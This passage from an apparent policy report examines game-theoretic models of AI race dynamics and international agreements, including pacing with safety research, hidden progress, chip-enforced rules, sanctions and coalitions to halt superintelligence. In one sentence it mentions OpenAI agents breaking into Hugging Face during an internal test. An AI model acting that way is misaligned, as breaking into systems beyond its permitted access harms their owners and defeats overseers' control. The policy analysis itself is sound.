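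A clear leader makes an agreement harder to reach in one respect, because the state that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. If one state would win 73% of the time if both paused, it prefers a mutual pause once *C* exceeds 0.4, but its rival prefers one only once *C* exceeds 2.8. With a still larger gap, the leader may pause alone while the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

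Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls and the founding of the safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. This is weaker evidence about governments than about the public. In September 2026, President Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The model does concern states, but it rests on optimistic assumptions: a pause removes the whole risk of catastrophe, neither side can secretly break it, and the decision is made once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections may also push real leaders towards short-term choices.

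In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time, rather than deciding once. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the companies' top speed. When the best model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Profits rise with a company's own capability and fall with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research once the companies have caught up with it.

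The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in one number, the effective hazard. Here α is the growth of a company's profits from its own progress, β is the damage from its rival's progress, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep pacing.
- If it lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
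- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half its top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research reaches 90% of its top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company then gains much less by racing ahead of safety. Funding safety research may therefore make restraint easier to sustain and the models safer.

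Between the boundaries, a company can't bring about restraint by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. It gets 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.340 if it first slows down. Both companies would do better by pacing together.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. The logic of waiting for safety research probably applies. But the companies in their model care only about profit, and no lead becomes decisive, so the follower never loses the ability to respond. A government that fears permanent domination faces a stronger temptation than these companies. But it may also care about its citizens' lives, which the companies ignore, and this would make it more cautious.

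### Hidden progress and the gain from defecting first

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. In a second version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each company hide its progress for a fixed time. A company that breaks the agreement can then build up a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead for the rest of the race. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of disaster whenever the best model is ahead of safety research, their condition works out as follows:

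| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest hidden period that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails even with a very short one |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

A unit of time is how long a company at top speed needs to gain one unit of capability, so the absolute numbers mean little and the pattern is more useful. Monitoring matters most when the danger is moderate, because faster monitoring can save an agreement that would otherwise fail. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators such as METR in companies to report on unreleased models.

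The paper assumes that a hidden model creates no risk until its release, which is doubtful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. If hidden models are dangerous too, a secret race is worse for everyone, including the company that starts it, than the paper implies. States may also be able to hide progress longer than companies can, because they have secret laboratories and can punish people who talk.

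*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement between states. Both would rely on AI chips with an extra, tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been doing or block forbidden work. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips report their activity and governments respond to violations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves enforce the rules, and only an agreed group of states can change those rules.

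In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If *W* is the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, the agreement holds when

*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, a state gains more by keeping the agreement as long as *q* is below 0.74. It would need almost three-to-one odds of winning before it gained by defecting. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (*W* = 2), the limit falls to 0.56, and the agreement is in danger unless detection is very fast.

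Aarne and Petrie think a state would usually gain less by cheating on an agreement that relies on verification than on one that relies on chips that enforce the rules themselves. With verification, the other side can abandon the rules the same day it discovers a violation. With built-in rules, a state that has secretly found a way to disable them can free its own chips while its rival's remain locked. The disadvantage of verification is that an agreement can collapse overnight, leaving large numbers of unrestricted chips available for a sudden race. Built-in rules would be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but they do not consider that especially plausible.

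Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as the paper acknowledges. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *q* in the first example drops from 0.74 to about 0.68, so the conclusion still holds but with less room for error. The technology is a bigger problem, because rival governments would have to trust the chip's design, supervise its production and keep track of older chips without the extra processor. Inspectors who examined one finished device in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a state might need only one compromised chip to get a model out of the system.

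### Ways to make defection costly

**Verification** shortens the time a state can gain from cheating, but inspections may expose secrets that an enemy could use. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Chips that prove only agreed facts, such as the size of a training run, might answer the Chinese objection but would not address the American one.

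**Loss of membership benefits** is easier to impose than most punishments because the other members only have to stop supplying something. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a version for companies. A regulator would arrange deals between developers to share data or computing power, charge a fee to fund safety research, and exclude anyone who arranged deals without it. A developer that values each period at 80% of the one before would give up the equivalent of four periods of future gains to save one fee. Among states, this threat is much stronger against a country that needs foreign chips than against one that makes them.

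**Sanctions** also harm the countries that impose them. Barrett points out that a larger breach calls for a larger punishment, which is less credible because it harms the countries imposing it more. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible partly because, without them, the production that members had banned would have moved abroad. Members of an AI agreement would have a similar reason to stop selling chips to a country where developers were moving to escape the rules. They would find it harder to stop buying that country's AI services if their own companies depended on them.

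**Threats of sabotage** don't require a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. The threat might work against a cheat that no longer fears sanctions because it expects to win. But the threatening state has to know which data centre to attack and be confident that the alarm isn't false. The victim might also see an attack on its computers as the start of a war. Even successful sabotage may delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

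### Coalitions to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes that states stop developing more capable AI until they know how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would probably have to lead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement to a wartime coalition of rivals. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

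On this view, deterrence isn't enough, because some powerful people want superintelligence so much that no threat will stop them. The coalition would have to make it impossible for anyone, including its own members' companies, to build it. It would control chips and research as well as finished models. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less than the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output.

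The alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan shows that deep mistrust doesn't rule out cooperation, but also that the cooperation may not last. Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while the war against Japan was still going on, and the civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat. MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and its proposed halt to AI development might have to last for decades. If the halt worked, the danger would start to look remote, and governments would wonder why they were still giving up the benefits of AI.

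A member of a halt could also hope to win by building the system that the others had given up, a temptation the wartime allies did not face. MIRI's case depends on at least one superpower being fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other doubting its safety enough to stop. If both believed that it would kill everyone, the stag-hunt payoffs would apply and verification might be enough. Neither government has acted as though it believes this.

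Under a separate proposal, middle powers, which have influence but cannot compete at the frontier, would start an agreement without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's research, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. As it grew, outsiders would lose more by staying out, until each superpower might prefer joining to being the last one outside.

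The starting threshold is a sensible way to keep early members from facing American or Chinese retaliation alone, though it is hard to meet. The EU, Japan and Britain together produce more than 20% of the world's output, but even with Canada, South Korea and Australia they have fewer than 800 million people, less than half the population required. The group would need India or several countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India has joined the American-led Pax Silica, and Indonesia and Brazil have signed up to China's WAICO.

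Barrett's objection to large punishments applies here. Completely isolating the United States would devastate the countries that did it, many of which also rely on American troops. A threat to treat research in a nuclear-armed country as an armed attack is even less credible. Chatham House says many middle powers worry more about losing access to frontier technology than about controlling it.

Chatham House considers cooperation on AI almost impossible at present and expects lasting rules to come, if at all, in response to a crisis. This is too pessimistic about modest agreements, since the United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, but it seems about right for an agreement to halt AI development. A crisis could raise both governments' estimates of the danger at the same time, which a coalition of outsiders could not easily do. But it might also persuade each government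 that it needs better AI quickly to defend itself.

### How the three forms hold up

Blocs, alliances and ad hoc networks differ in how quickly they would notice a defection and what they could do about it.

| | Detection | Punishment | Exit | A change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc | Strong in the EU, which can demand documents and test models; weak in Pax Silica and WAICO | Fines in the EU; elsewhere mainly loss of chips or investment | A member can leave the EU two years after giving notice; a signatory can ignore a declaration at once | EU law continues; a looser programme depends on its leading power |
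| Alliance | Good intelligence on outsiders, less on what allies' own companies do | Loss of secrets or access, mostly at the strongest member's discretion | Usually slow for the treaty, immediate for access to models | The treaty usually survives, but the terms of access may not |
| Ad hoc network | Only what members choose to show, unless they agree on inspections | Others stop sharing in return | Immediate | Survives if it asks for little |

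The EU comes closest to having an outside enforcer, at least for companies that sell in Europe. No other bloc with an interest in AI has anything similar. Punishment within an alliance is real but one-sided. The United States cut allies off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 and restored access within three weeks. Its allies had no comparable way to punish it.

Elections can weaken an agreement even if nobody cheats. Suppose a government values next year at 95% of this year. In the first game above, it would keep an agreement with a detection delay of up to 13 years. Now suppose elections come every four years, and each has an even chance of bringing in a government that drops the agreement. The effective weight on next year falls to about 80%, and the longest tolerable delay falls to three years. A government that expects its successor, or its partner's, to drop the agreement has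 a reason to cheat first.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed in roughly this way. It had intrusive inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A new American president withdrew in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, but treaties offer only partial protection against withdrawal. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and left it in 2019, after giving six months' notice.

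Making exit difficult therefore has drawbacks. States bargain harder over terms they cannot escape, as Fearon's model predicts, and may refuse to sign at all. Easy exit also protects a state that keeps its word, because it can stop complying as soon as it catches another state cheating. Under an agreement to limit AI training, a notice period for withdrawal would be most useful if inspections continued until the last day, so that a departing state could not use the time to build a lead in secret.

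The testing network of AI safety institutes survived the change of American government because its members had to do almost nothing to keep it going. The United States and China would have to do a great deal to keep an agreement to slow AI development, and they share no bloc or alliance that could enforce it. They would have to write inspections and penalties into the agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile agreements, before either country believed it was about to win the AI race.
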